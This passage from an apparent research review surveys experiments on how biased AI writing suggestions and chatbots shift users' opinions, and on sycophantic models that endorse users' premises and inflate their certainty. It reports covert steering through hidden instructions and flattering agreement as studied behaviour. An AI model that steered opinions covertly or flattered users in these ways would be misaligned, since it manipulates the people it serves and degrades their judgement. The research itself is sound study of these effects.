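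The phrases for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, one group received neutral phrases, another received phrases that fit a stereotype of women, such as "friendly and approachable", and a third received phrases that contradicted it, such as "confident in financial analysis". Participants accepted roughly three quarters of the suggestions, which made up about 40% of the words in their evaluations.

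The suggestions clearly changed the evaluations and some impressions of Jennifer. Participants rated the two applicants against each other on seven-point scales. Compared with neutral phrases, the competence phrases made Jennifer seem 0.39 points less warm, and the warmth phrases made her seem 0.35 points warmer. The phrases had weaker effects on how competent she seemed. The warmth phrases lowered her rating for technical skill, but ratings of her leadership and assertiveness did not reliably change.

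The phrases had no detectable effect on whom participants would hire. Participants chose Jennifer 44% of the time with the competence phrases, 41% with the neutral ones and 39% with the warmth phrases, differences that could easily be due to chance. With around 220 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would matter to a real applicant.

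Liu and colleagues do claim an effect on pay. With neutral phrases, participants offered Jennifer $984 a year less than John, a statistically significant gap. With the competence phrases, the gap was $356 and not significant, and the paper describes it as eliminated. But one gap being significant and the other not doesn't show that the two differ. The paper's figures imply a standard error of about $450 on the $628 difference between them, so chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. The gap was also smaller with the warmth phrases ($671) than with the neutral ones, although the warmth phrases should have hurt Jennifer.

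The changes in Jennifer's warmth ratings are better supported, but they may not reflect changes in what participants believed. Participants could see their own evaluations at the top of the page while rating the applicants, so someone who had accepted the phrase "friendly and approachable" could give a matching score with or without believing it. The suggestions may also have supplied false information. In the two groups with slanted phrases, Liu and colleagues gave the model an altered version of the reference from Jennifer's internship supervisor, so it could mention qualities for which the real résumé gave less support. Participants could no longer check the résumé when they gave their ratings.

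### Political opinions after a chat

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot instead of a writing assistant. The researchers assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics, asked the model about them, and then gave their opinions again. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage and which conservatives tend to support.

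On topics that conservatives support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as Democrats who used the neutral one. The liberal chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. On topics that liberals support, the conservative chatbot had a larger effect, making the odds of such a shift about four times as high in both parties.

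The conservative chatbot didn't move Republicans on conservative topics, perhaps because they already agreed with it. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot moved nobody further than the neutral one did. Fisher and colleagues found that the neutral chatbot also shifted both parties in a liberal direction on those topics. It could have done so without being biased, by informing people about the topics. For example, one topic was the Lacey Act, a US law against trafficking in illegally taken wildlife, and someone who learns for the first time what the law does may well approve of it.

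In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services. They proposed a split, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot raised the share for veterans by an average of 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.0) and for public safety by 3.0, and cut education by 5.7 and welfare by 2.7. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. They also cut veterans' services, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

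These are substantial changes from a conversation that averaged about five messages. But nearly half of the participants in the budget task asked the chatbot what it thought, and asking for advice and then following it is different from absorbing an opinion while writing. People were also much more likely to notice the bias than they were with inline suggestions. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people with a biased chatbot recognised the bias. They shifted about as much as those who didn't, although Fisher and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. People recognise bias only after the conversation has started, so comparing these two groups raises the same selection problem as comparing people by whether they rejected suggestions. The groups were also small.

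### Replications and demand effects

The evidence that inline suggestions change opinions on public issues comes mainly from one research group. Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 paper also worked on the 2026 study. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the same team had repeated the original experiment with a different topic and swayed participants again. Bhat and colleagues later analysed the writing logs of 1,291 of the original participants, but this isn't a replication because it used the same people. The consistent results across topics and models make a fluke unlikely, but they don't show whether the effect depends on features that all of the group's experiments share, such as paid online participants and a survey soon after writing.

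One concern with these experiments is that participants may guess what the researchers hope to find. To address this, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about opinions of social media or how people use writing assistants, and only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose 14% of the people whose assistant praised social media had guessed the purpose, and all of them had said that social media is good in order to please the researchers. About a third of them would have said so anyway, so the share giving that answer would have risen by about 9 percentage points. The actual rise was 10 points, slightly more than even this extreme assumption would produce, and in reality some people who guessed the purpose would have answered honestly or resisted. However, the calculation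 doesn't count people who may have responded to a hint that they couldn't put into words when asked.

Participants may also have wanted to look consistent. A person who has just posted five sentences in praise of social media may feel foolish telling the same researchers a few minutes later that it is bad for society. Asking her about the purpose of the study won't reveal this, because she isn't trying to confirm a hypothesis. Questions on unrelated topics won't make her forget what she wrote, and measuring her opinion weeks before the task doesn't help because the pressure comes from the essay. Researchers could instead ask her again in a survey that looks unrelated and seems to be run by someone else. If her answer still leaned towards the assistant's side, a wish to look consistent would be a poor explanation.

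### How much carries over to ordinary assistants

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strongly one-sided assistant to test whether this kind of influence was possible at all, and they expect most assistants in real products to lean less. An assistant that favoured one side in 60% of its suggestions and the other in 40% would have a difference of 20 percentage points, about a quarter of the difference among the full sentences in their experiment. If the shift in attitudes shrank in proportion, which is an untested assumption, d would be about 0.05. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 6,000 people in each group, so an experiment of the usual size would probably miss it.

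Ordinary assistants also adapt to the writer. GPT-3 tended to continue a participant's argument until the researchers added a second instruction to prevent this. Without such an instruction, a person who starts with a clear position will often see suggestions that agree with her, which might make her more confident but won't move her towards the opposite view. The experiments are more informative about someone who pauses before taking a position, because the suggestions then depend mostly on the model's own leaning.

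AI suggestions may have little effect when they lean toward what people would have written anyway. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) studied predictive text in story writing and found that suggestions that always fit gender stereotypes made stories only slightly more stereotyped, if at all, than stories written without suggestions. The Republicans who already supported conservative causes are a similar case. So an assistant that repeats majority opinion could leave most users' views unchanged while still shifting those of people in the minority.

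A company could deliberately make a product one-sided with only the kind of hidden instructions that Jakesch and colleagues used. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 studies, called bias built explicitly into AI tools a very plausible scenario. The experiments are a fairly direct test of such a product.

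The choice of topics probably made people's opinions easier to change. Jakesch and colleagues wanted a question on which views were mixed and not too entrenched, and Fisher and colleagues picked topics that few people had heard of. The 2026 study is a harder test because it included the death penalty, on which many people have firm views. But its average over four topics could hide a small effect on the death penalty and a larger one on genetically modified organisms.

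Several experiments also required people to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues made participants request suggestions at least eight times, Fisher and colleagues required at least three messages in each task, and Hossain and colleagues had students send at least three prompts for their career plans. Outside an experiment, people can turn an assistant off. They may also care more about a letter to a local paper than about a five-sentence post for $1.50, and give it more thought. However, when Röttger and colleagues gave people ordinary assistants and asked them to correct the paragraphs to match their own opinions, most made no changes. Jakesch and colleagues think their experiment could also underestimate the influence of a weak leaning, because a person who uses an assistant every day sees far more suggestions than any participant did.

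None of these experiments gave people an ordinary writing assistant and then measured their attitudes. The closest evidence comes from conversations. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 models vote 100 times each in a simulated election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and 16 of them chose Biden every time. The researchers then recruited 935 registered US voters and had 695 of them discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, without asking the models to persuade anyone. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants had grown from 0.7% to 4.6%.

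Nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him, and 24% of neutral participants moved towards Biden. Biden's supporters showed no significant change. Ordinary fluctuation could explain some of the drop among Trump's supporters, because a person who starts at 100% can only move down, but it should have lowered support among Biden's supporters too. The result suggests that a model can shift opinions without being told to take a side, at least for models from 2024 in conversations about politics. Potter and colleagues could not determine why the shift happened. Neutral participants moved more when the model's answers favoured Biden more, as one would expect if the leaning was responsible. But the researchers did not vary the leaning at random, and participants whose questions already favoured Biden may have received more favourable answers.

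## Why writing with suggestions might change an opinion

In the experiments of 2023 and 2026, attitudes moved towards the side the assistant favoured, but the researchers did not design either experiment to find out why. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan this and offered three possible explanations from older psychology. People may change their attitude to match what they wrote, infer their attitude from what they wrote, or recall one side's arguments more easily. They may also have learned something new, deferred to an assistant they took for an expert, or lost their train of thought when the grey suggestions appeared.

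The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If new facts caused the shift, showing people the other side's facts should reverse it. If people treat their own text as evidence of what they think, those facts might have little effect, and marking which sentences came from the assistant could help more.

### New information

The simplest explanation is that suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered, as happened to Ruth with the rare-disease groups. If so, the same arguments should be about as persuasive in any format, and people who already know them should hardly change their opinions.

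Inline suggestions moved people more than a list of the assistant's arguments did, so the format mattered. The topic of the 2023 experiment also makes it hard to explain the effect by new information, because few American adults can have been unaware that social media connects people or that it can be addictive. People can still fail to think of points they already know, though. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that misinformation and hate speech would not have occurred to them without the suggestions.

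Jakesch and colleagues also point out, against this explanation, that the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If good arguments had persuaded people, their opinions should have shifted towards that side as the post went on. People who wrote alone tended to open with two positive statements and end with a criticism. People with either assistant followed much the same pattern, but were more positive or more negative throughout, depending on the assistant.

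This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a suggestion can supply a persuasive argument before the writer finishes the first sentence, and the model wrote part of some first sentences. The posts also record only what people wrote at each point, and nobody measured their attitudes until the end.

### Deference to an expert

A writer might adopt the assistant's view because she thinks it knows more than she does, without weighing its arguments. Most participants in the 2023 study thought the assistant was knowledgeable, including 84% of those who said they had agreed with it. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees said the vocabulary sounded like "somebody who has researched on it", and so "I kinda started believing in it". By the fifth sentence, the interviewee was pressing the tab key without reading suggestions to the end.

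People defer to AI in other settings. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials where the system's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% of those where it matched. But those participants knew that the system had been trained for this task, and it stated its answer directly. An inline suggestion appears as the rest of the writer's own sentence, so she may not think of it as anybody's opinion.

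In the 2026 study, telling people that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, though it should have if deference explained the shift. Comparing people who rated the assistant highly with people who didn't would not show whether deference was the cause, because people who have come to agree with the assistant have a reason to call it knowledgeable. Jakesch and colleagues also considered a more social form of deference, in which people go along with the assistant as they might with a person whose approval they want. They found no sign of this in participants' comments, although they had presented the assistant as a tool and given it no personality. Deference probably helps explain why people accept so much text, but it is a poorer explanation of what they say they believe afterwards.

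### Cognitive dissonance

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting thoughts and try to remove the conflict. Someone who has argued for a position she rejects can't undo what she said, but she can change her attitude to fit it. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had students do a very dull task, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. The usual interpretation is that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, while students paid only $1 had to reduce the conflict in some other way.

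Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay against their own view, and either stressed that the students could refuse or just told them to start. A student who knew she could refuse can't explain the essay by saying she had to write it, so her attitude should move further toward the position she argued. Psychologists call this method induced compliance.

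Writing with an assistant seems to fit the theory well. Nobody forces writers to accept a suggestion, and Bhat and colleagues' interviewees insisted that they could reject or change anything. One said, "I have my free will, I hope." If people bring their attitudes into line with their words because they chose those words freely, inline suggestions should be a powerful way of changing minds.

The evidence for that idea was always weak. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) collected 104 earlier experiments of this type and found an average of about 17 people per condition. Detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 people per condition. None of the experiments had that many, and none was preregistered.

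*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was a large test based on a 1983 experiment. In the original, 30 students, 10 per condition, wrote about banning alcohol on campus, and the effect was very large (d = 2.40). The replication recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Almost everywhere, the topic was a rise in tuition fees, which students could be expected to dislike. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group did the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that it was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then rated the fee rise from 1 to 9.

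Students who were told they could refuse to argue for the fee rise felt freer than students who were simply instructed to, but their attitudes were no different. The first group rated the rise 2.60 on average and the second 2.66 (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who wrote about other policies rated it lower, at 2.14. The difference between them and the students who freely argued for the rise was d = 0.26 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34).

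Writing against one's own view does make one somewhat more favourable to the position, as the classic claim held, but this does not depend on having a choice, as the claim also held. The effect is also smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest. Most students had given their opinion at least a week earlier. Since then, those who freely argued for the rise had moved up by a full point, but those who wrote about other policies had moved up too, by half a point.

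Some dissonance researchers blamed the test. Students who had only received instructions still rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, near the middle of the scale, so these researchers argued that they may have felt some dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier experiments had found even higher ratings in the equivalent group, and that researchers had taken all nine as support for the theory. Their reply is fair, but more forceful instructions might still have produced a difference. They also say that a single method cannot refute the whole theory.

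It is unclear whether the surviving effect comes from dissonance. Students who argued for higher fees felt more conflicted while writing than the others did (2.6 against 1.9 on a five-point scale). But among those who freely argued for the rise, the ones who felt most conflicted ended up least in favour of it, and adjusting for these feelings did not shrink the difference between the groups. Dissonance could still be the cause if changing one's mind relieves the conflict, because the people who changed most would then report the least conflict. In that case, though, a low rating would be compatible with both a lot of dissonance and none.

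The students in the replication had no assistant, yet writing one-sided text for five minutes moved their attitudes by about as much as the assistants did in 2023. The comparison is rough, since the topics differed and the students had to argue for one side throughout. But it shows that an effect of this size doesn't require a persuasive machine.

Cognitive dissonance does not explain assisted writing well, because it requires people to write things they disagree with. Bhat and colleagues' interviewees mostly accepted suggestions that they agreed with or at least did not object to. When they disagreed, they tended to delete the text or argue with it. Few of them wrote against their own views, as a student does when defending higher fees.

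### Self-perception

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem explained the same experiments without assuming that participants felt discomfort. According to his theory of self-perception, people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by looking at what they did and the circumstances in which they did it. Someone who praised a dull task for only $1 presumably didn't mind it much. Bem described the experiments to people who had not taken part, and they guessed the pattern of results fairly well, although they could not have felt the participants' tension.

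Psychologists spent some years testing which theory was right. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants a harmless pill and told some of them it would make them tense. Those participants did not change their attitudes after writing against their own view, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. This suggests that discomfort matters, though the experiment had only 10 people per condition. In 1977, Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed a compromise in which dissonance explains attitude change when people defend positions they reject, and self-perception explains it when they express positions they find acceptable.

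By that division, most assisted writing falls under self-perception. Clare had a low opinion of social media at first, but she found the phrase she accepted tolerable. When she answered the questionnaire, the most recent evidence she had of her own opinion was a post in which she had praised social media.

The theory predicts that people without settled views will shift most. It also predicts that writers will shift less if they think of a sentence as the assistant's, because they then won't take it as evidence of their own views. Nobody has tested the second prediction with a writing assistant. The interviews suggest that writers treat accepted text as their own because they could have changed it. One writer noticed moving away from a neutral position and "was fine with it" because the text could always be taken back.

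Experiments on choice blindness show that people often accept and defend answers they did not give. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People did not notice most of the switches and explained why they had chosen the face they were given, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. Participants filled in a questionnaire on a clipboard that secretly replaced some of the statements with their opposites, then went through their answers with the experimenter. A majority accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it.

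Assisted writers are in a similar position, except that they saw the suggested text appear. But self-perception isn't the only possible explanation for choice blindness. Someone who has to defend an answer starts looking for reasons to support it, and those reasons could change her attitude even if she infers nothing from the answer itself. She might also defend it just to avoid looking foolish in front of the experimenter.

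The hiring experiment has the same ambiguity. An article from the University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid, and Liked* attributes the experiment's results to the words evaluators used as they wrote. Participants whose ratings of Jennifer matched those words may have inferred their opinion of her from what they had written, or they may have just been trying to be consistent.

Self-perception least easily explains any change of opinion in people who accepted none of the assistant's text. For this explanation to hold, they must have inferred their new attitude from words they typed themselves, so the assistant must have influenced those words too.

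### How reactive writing works

Bhat and colleagues looked for that kind of influence. They had 19 people from the US and UK write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised it, and interviewed each person for 30 to 45 minutes immediately afterwards. A tool replayed the session from its logs, showing the text as it was written, the cursor and every suggestion. The interviewer paused the replay whenever something happened and asked what the writer had been thinking.

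According to standard theories of writing, a writer starts from the topic, searches memory for ideas, and then puts them into words. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions interrupted this search. One writer described stopping to compose the next thought when, "bingo, here comes a sentence. Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing." The researchers call this reactive writing, in which the writer mainly judges and extends suggestions instead of forming ideas first.

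One participant, whom the paper calls P7, planned to describe how social media helps people with particular interests find one another, and had philosophical debates and hobbies in mind. As P7 began to type, grey text appeared with general praise of social media, roughly in line with what P7 had been thinking. P7 then stopped planning and read the suggestion instead.

P7 would not have written the suggested sentences but accepted them because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". They seemed a little generic, so P7 set out to describe how the worldwide connections they mentioned come about. After accepting the assistant's sentence, P7 also "wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it", and did so from personal experience. P7 was unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so P7 cut the word "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", which if anything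 made the claim less qualified.

When the interviewer asked whether the assistant had been an influence, P7 did not think so, having turned down some of its suggestions. But P7 had meant to start from the experiences, and instead used them to support the assistant's claim. P7's sentence about explaining "why I said it" also describes something much like what happens in the choice-blindness experiments, though P7 knew the claim had come from the assistant.

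P7 had intended to be positive anyway. P15 had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Rejecting a suggestion could also change the text. P5 was critical of social media but received suggestions that favored it, felt an urge to argue with them, and so wrote about topics they had introduced. P6, a trained writer, tried typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

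These accounts need some caution because people can fluently explain decisions they never made, as choice blindness shows. A question like "What did this suggestion make you think?" also presupposes that the suggestion made the writer think something. The logs of the 2023 experiment provide a check that doesn't depend on memory.

### Topics in the text people typed themselves

Timings from writing sessions support the idea that suggestions took up attention. Bhat and colleagues had logs from 1,291 sessions, 829 of them with an assistant, after removing incomplete and unusual records. Assisted writers took about 31% of their text from the model but finished only 7.5% sooner, in about 249 seconds compared with 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the pauses of people who wrote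 alone. Assisted writers therefore spent roughly 40 extra seconds not typing, presumably reading.

To trace ideas, the researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics, such as "loneliness" or "news and learning". Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. People had typed about half of the essay text on that topic themselves.

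Across all topics, each suggestion was associated with about 4.4 more words on its topic in the finished essay. Writers typed 1.95 of those words, or more than two fifths, themselves. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that their essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that they typed something about it themselves were 1.65 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.50 to 1.82). If 20% of people would mention a topic without seeing a suggestion, these odds mean that about 50% of those who see one mention the topic, and about 29% type something about it themselves.

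Bhat and colleagues say that this analysis is "not strictly causal". There is reason to doubt that all of the 1.65 comes from the assistant, because the model continued whatever the writer had just typed. Someone who began a sentence about bullying would probably see a suggestion about bullying, and the analysis would count the writer's own words as if the suggestion had prompted them. Some topics, such as friends and family, are also common in both people's writing and models' output.

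Random assignment offers a way around this problem. Chance decided who got which assistant, so if people with the critical assistant typed more about addiction than people with the other one, the assistant must have caused the difference. Bhat and colleagues compare whole essays, which would differ anyway because they include accepted suggestions. Researchers could use the logs to make the same comparison for typed text alone, and to count only words typed after the first suggestion on a topic. Until someone does this, the 1.65 is best read as an upper estimate of the influence on what people typed.

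Suggestions can shift a writer's opinion towards one side only if the ideas that replace her own favour that side and affect her answer when someone later asks what she thinks. Interruption alone does not explain the shift, because a phone that rang at every pause would also interrupt her search for ideas but would not make her more favourable to social media.

### Biased scanning

Biased scanning, an idea from research by Irving Janis and others on role-playing, could explain how arguing for a position changes an opinion. A person who argues for one side searches her memory for points that support it and pays little attention to the rest. When someone asks for her opinion soon afterwards, the supporting points come to mind first and she bases her answer on them. This can happen even if she already knew all of those points.

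In a study published in 1954, Janis and Bert King compared people who gave a short talk from a prepared outline with people who only listened to it. The speakers changed their opinions more than the listeners did on two of the three topics. This resembles the finding that inline suggestions had a stronger effect than a list. A writer who has to continue from a suggestion needs to find something to say about it, which reading a list doesn't require.

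P1 described this process in the interviews. A suggestion had convinced P1 that there were more disadvantages, "and I started thinking less about the pros." Bhat and colleagues make a related comparison with news organisations, which may not change people's opinions on an issue but strongly affect which issues they think about.

Biased scanning also predicts that a writer like P5, who is provoked into arguing against the assistant, will move away from its position, because she searches her memory for points on her own side. The other explanations don't obviously predict this. If some people in a group went along with the suggestions and others argued against them, the group would show a small average shift that hides larger shifts in both directions.

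However, nobody has directly measured biased scanning in people using a writing assistant. The 2023 and 2026 experiments measured what people wrote and what they said they believed, but not what they could readily think of. Measuring that would mean asking people to list their thoughts on the topic before the attitude question, then checking whether the list leans towards the assistant's side.

### How well each explanation fits

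The table compares the explanations with four observations. The last observation, a shift in opinion among people who accepted no suggested text, is the least certain because those people chose not to accept any rather than being randomly assigned to that group.

| Explanation | Suggestions had a stronger effect than a list | Posts leaned from the first sentence | Few people noticed any influence | Attitudes shifted without accepted text |
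|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Counts against it, unless people skimmed the list | Fits if the first suggestion held a good argument | Counts against it slightly, since people can often name an argument that changed their mind | Fits |
| Deference to an expert | Counts against it if people trusted the list as much | Fits | Counts against conscious deference | Fits |
| Cognitive dissonance | Fits, since reading a list commits nobody to anything | Fits only if people wrote things they disagreed with | Unclear, since people may not connect discomfort with the assistant | Counts against it, unless people argued the assistant's side in their own words |
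| Self-perception | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits only if suggestions changed what people typed |
| Biased scanning | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Interruption | Fits | Fits if the first pause brought a suggestion | Fits in part, since some people noticed the interruption but not its effect | Fits, with help from another explanation |

Biased scanning fits the observations best, partly because it is so flexible that almost anything that gets a person thinking about one side would count. The explanations account for the lean from the first sentence almost equally well, and the two observations that do distinguish them are the most open to doubt. For example, the list may have had a weaker effect just because people spent less time with its arguments.

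New information probably contributes for people who know little about the topic, and deference for those who stop reading what they accept. Dissonance may matter when someone signs a text she disagrees with. For the typical writer, who has a mild opinion and accepts suggestions that seem unobjectionable, the two strongest explanations are self-perception and biased scanning, which interruption makes easier.

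### An experiment to separate the two strongest

Self-perception and biased scanning are hard to tell apart because a person who writes a one-sided post is usually also thinking of one-sided arguments. To separate them, an experiment would have to change either the post or the arguments she has in mind, but not both, just before asking for her opinion.

As in 2023, the experiment would randomly assign people to write with an assistant that praised social media or one that criticised it. Before the attitude question, half of each group would read six short arguments by other people, three on each side, and the other half would read six sentences about something unrelated. The arguments would remind people of both sides, but reading them commits nobody to a position, so people would still have the same evidence from their own behaviour.

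Separately, half of the participants would see one true statement about their post, such as "Your post argued that social media is mostly good for society". This would remind them of what they did without reminding them of any reasons. The other half would see the post's length instead.

If biased scanning is responsible, reading both sides' arguments should shrink the gap in attitudes between people whose assistants favor opposite sides, and the reminder should make little difference. If self-perception is responsible, the reminder should widen the gap and the arguments should make little difference. If both treatments have the predicted effects, both processes are probably involved. If neither does, dissonance and deference would be worth reconsidering.

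A reminder could also make people want to look consistent, so the attitude question should come in a survey that seems to belong to a different study. In 2023 the gap was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the arguments cut that gap in half, the experiment would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, roughly twice as many as Jakesch and colleagues recruited.

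## Assistants that agree with the writer

Most of the assistants described so far pushed people towards a side that researchers had chosen. An assistant can also push a writer further towards her own side, or make her surer of it, as a chatbot's praise did with Marta.

### Agreeing with a claim and accepting its premises

Sycophancy is hard to identify because an honest answer can also be polite and agree with the user. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions for it: the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts towards it, and the shift compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction the user needed. To check the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

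If Marta writes that closing the street will clean the air outside the school and the assistant replies that she is right, she can see the open agreement and discount it. If she asks for a paragraph on how much cleaner the air will be, the assistant may write one without saying that she is right. The paragraph would still assume that the cars will disappear, when they might take the road behind the school instead. Li and colleagues call this premise endorsement. It is harder to notice than open agreement, and asking for help with writing makes it more likely, because a request for a better version of an argument takes the argument for granted.

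AI models often endorse what users have done and favor the side users are leaning toward. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models on questions from users who said which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and newer models were no worse than those from 2024.

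### How a guess can become a conviction

Marta has noticed that more children than usual were off school this winter. She asks the assistant whether the traffic could be to blame, but says it's only a thought. The assistant calls this a perceptive connection and explains that exhaust fumes irritate the airways. She adds that absences peaked just before Christmas, when the street is busiest, and it replies that this is the pattern one would expect. She then asks for a paragraph on how closing the street would reduce absences. The assistant writes three confident sentences, and she puts them in her letter.

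The paragraph restates the writer's idea in better prose but gives her no new evidence. Fumes also irritated children's airways in earlier winters, when fewer children were absent. She had noticed the Christmas peak herself, and colds and flu would explain it just as well.

Suppose she first gave the idea a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If she treats each of the three replies as twice as likely when the idea is true as when it is false, her odds double three times, to 8 to 4, or 67%. But the assistant would have been just as encouraging if she had suggested flu or damp classrooms. Its replies were equally likely whether or not the traffic was to blame, so they should not have changed her odds.

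Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general result. They imagine a person who follows the rules of probability perfectly but believes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world, when it actually picks examples that fit her current hypothesis. Each example makes her surer of that hypothesis. Across many such people, confidence grows in right and wrong hypotheses alike, so the average probability they give to the truth stays the same.

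In one experiment, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and then GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. When the unmodified model chose the sequences, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the sequences were random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

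A third group saw sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. Their confidence fell by 20.6 points, but only 14.1% found the rule, so learning that one idea is wrong doesn't necessarily lead people to the right one. The task is also artificial, because people don't come to it with a theory they already care about.

### What changed in the users

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, a topic on which people have existing views. One group's chatbot was instructed to validate their views, another's was instructed to question them, and the third's had no special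 instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less so. People who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw that chatbot as unbiased, whereas people who had talked to a questioning chatbot saw theirs as highly biased. The third experiment (1,183 people) tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. A user who ignores the compliments may therefore still be influenced by the one-sided facts.

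These results come from chatbots instructed to agree. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the models without special instructions had no detectable effect on attitudes.

In the most realistic of Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The endorsing model agreed about as often as commercial ones do. Compared with users of the disapproving model, its users rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger among another 1,605 people who read replies about imagined conflicts. Their judgements did not detectably change when they were told that a reply came from a person rather than an AI, or when its tone was warmer.

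These numbers are hard to interpret because they compare a model that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side, and the second model's disapproval could account for much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral model that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In their longest study, which lasted three weeks, they assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic model were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one.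 They also did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (d = 0.06). In a separate study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic model did not blame the other person more than those who discussed one with a neutral model.

Using a sycophantic model for three weeks left people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than using a neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

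A smaller experiment also suggests that assistants that challenge people may affect their beliefs more than assistants that agree with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first was more likely than the ordinary version to lower people's confidence. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly, but with about 50 people per version, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest difference. Another 198 people used the same versions for feedback on emails they had drafted. The final emails were of similar quality, but people found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying.

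### An agreeable assistant that brought people closer together

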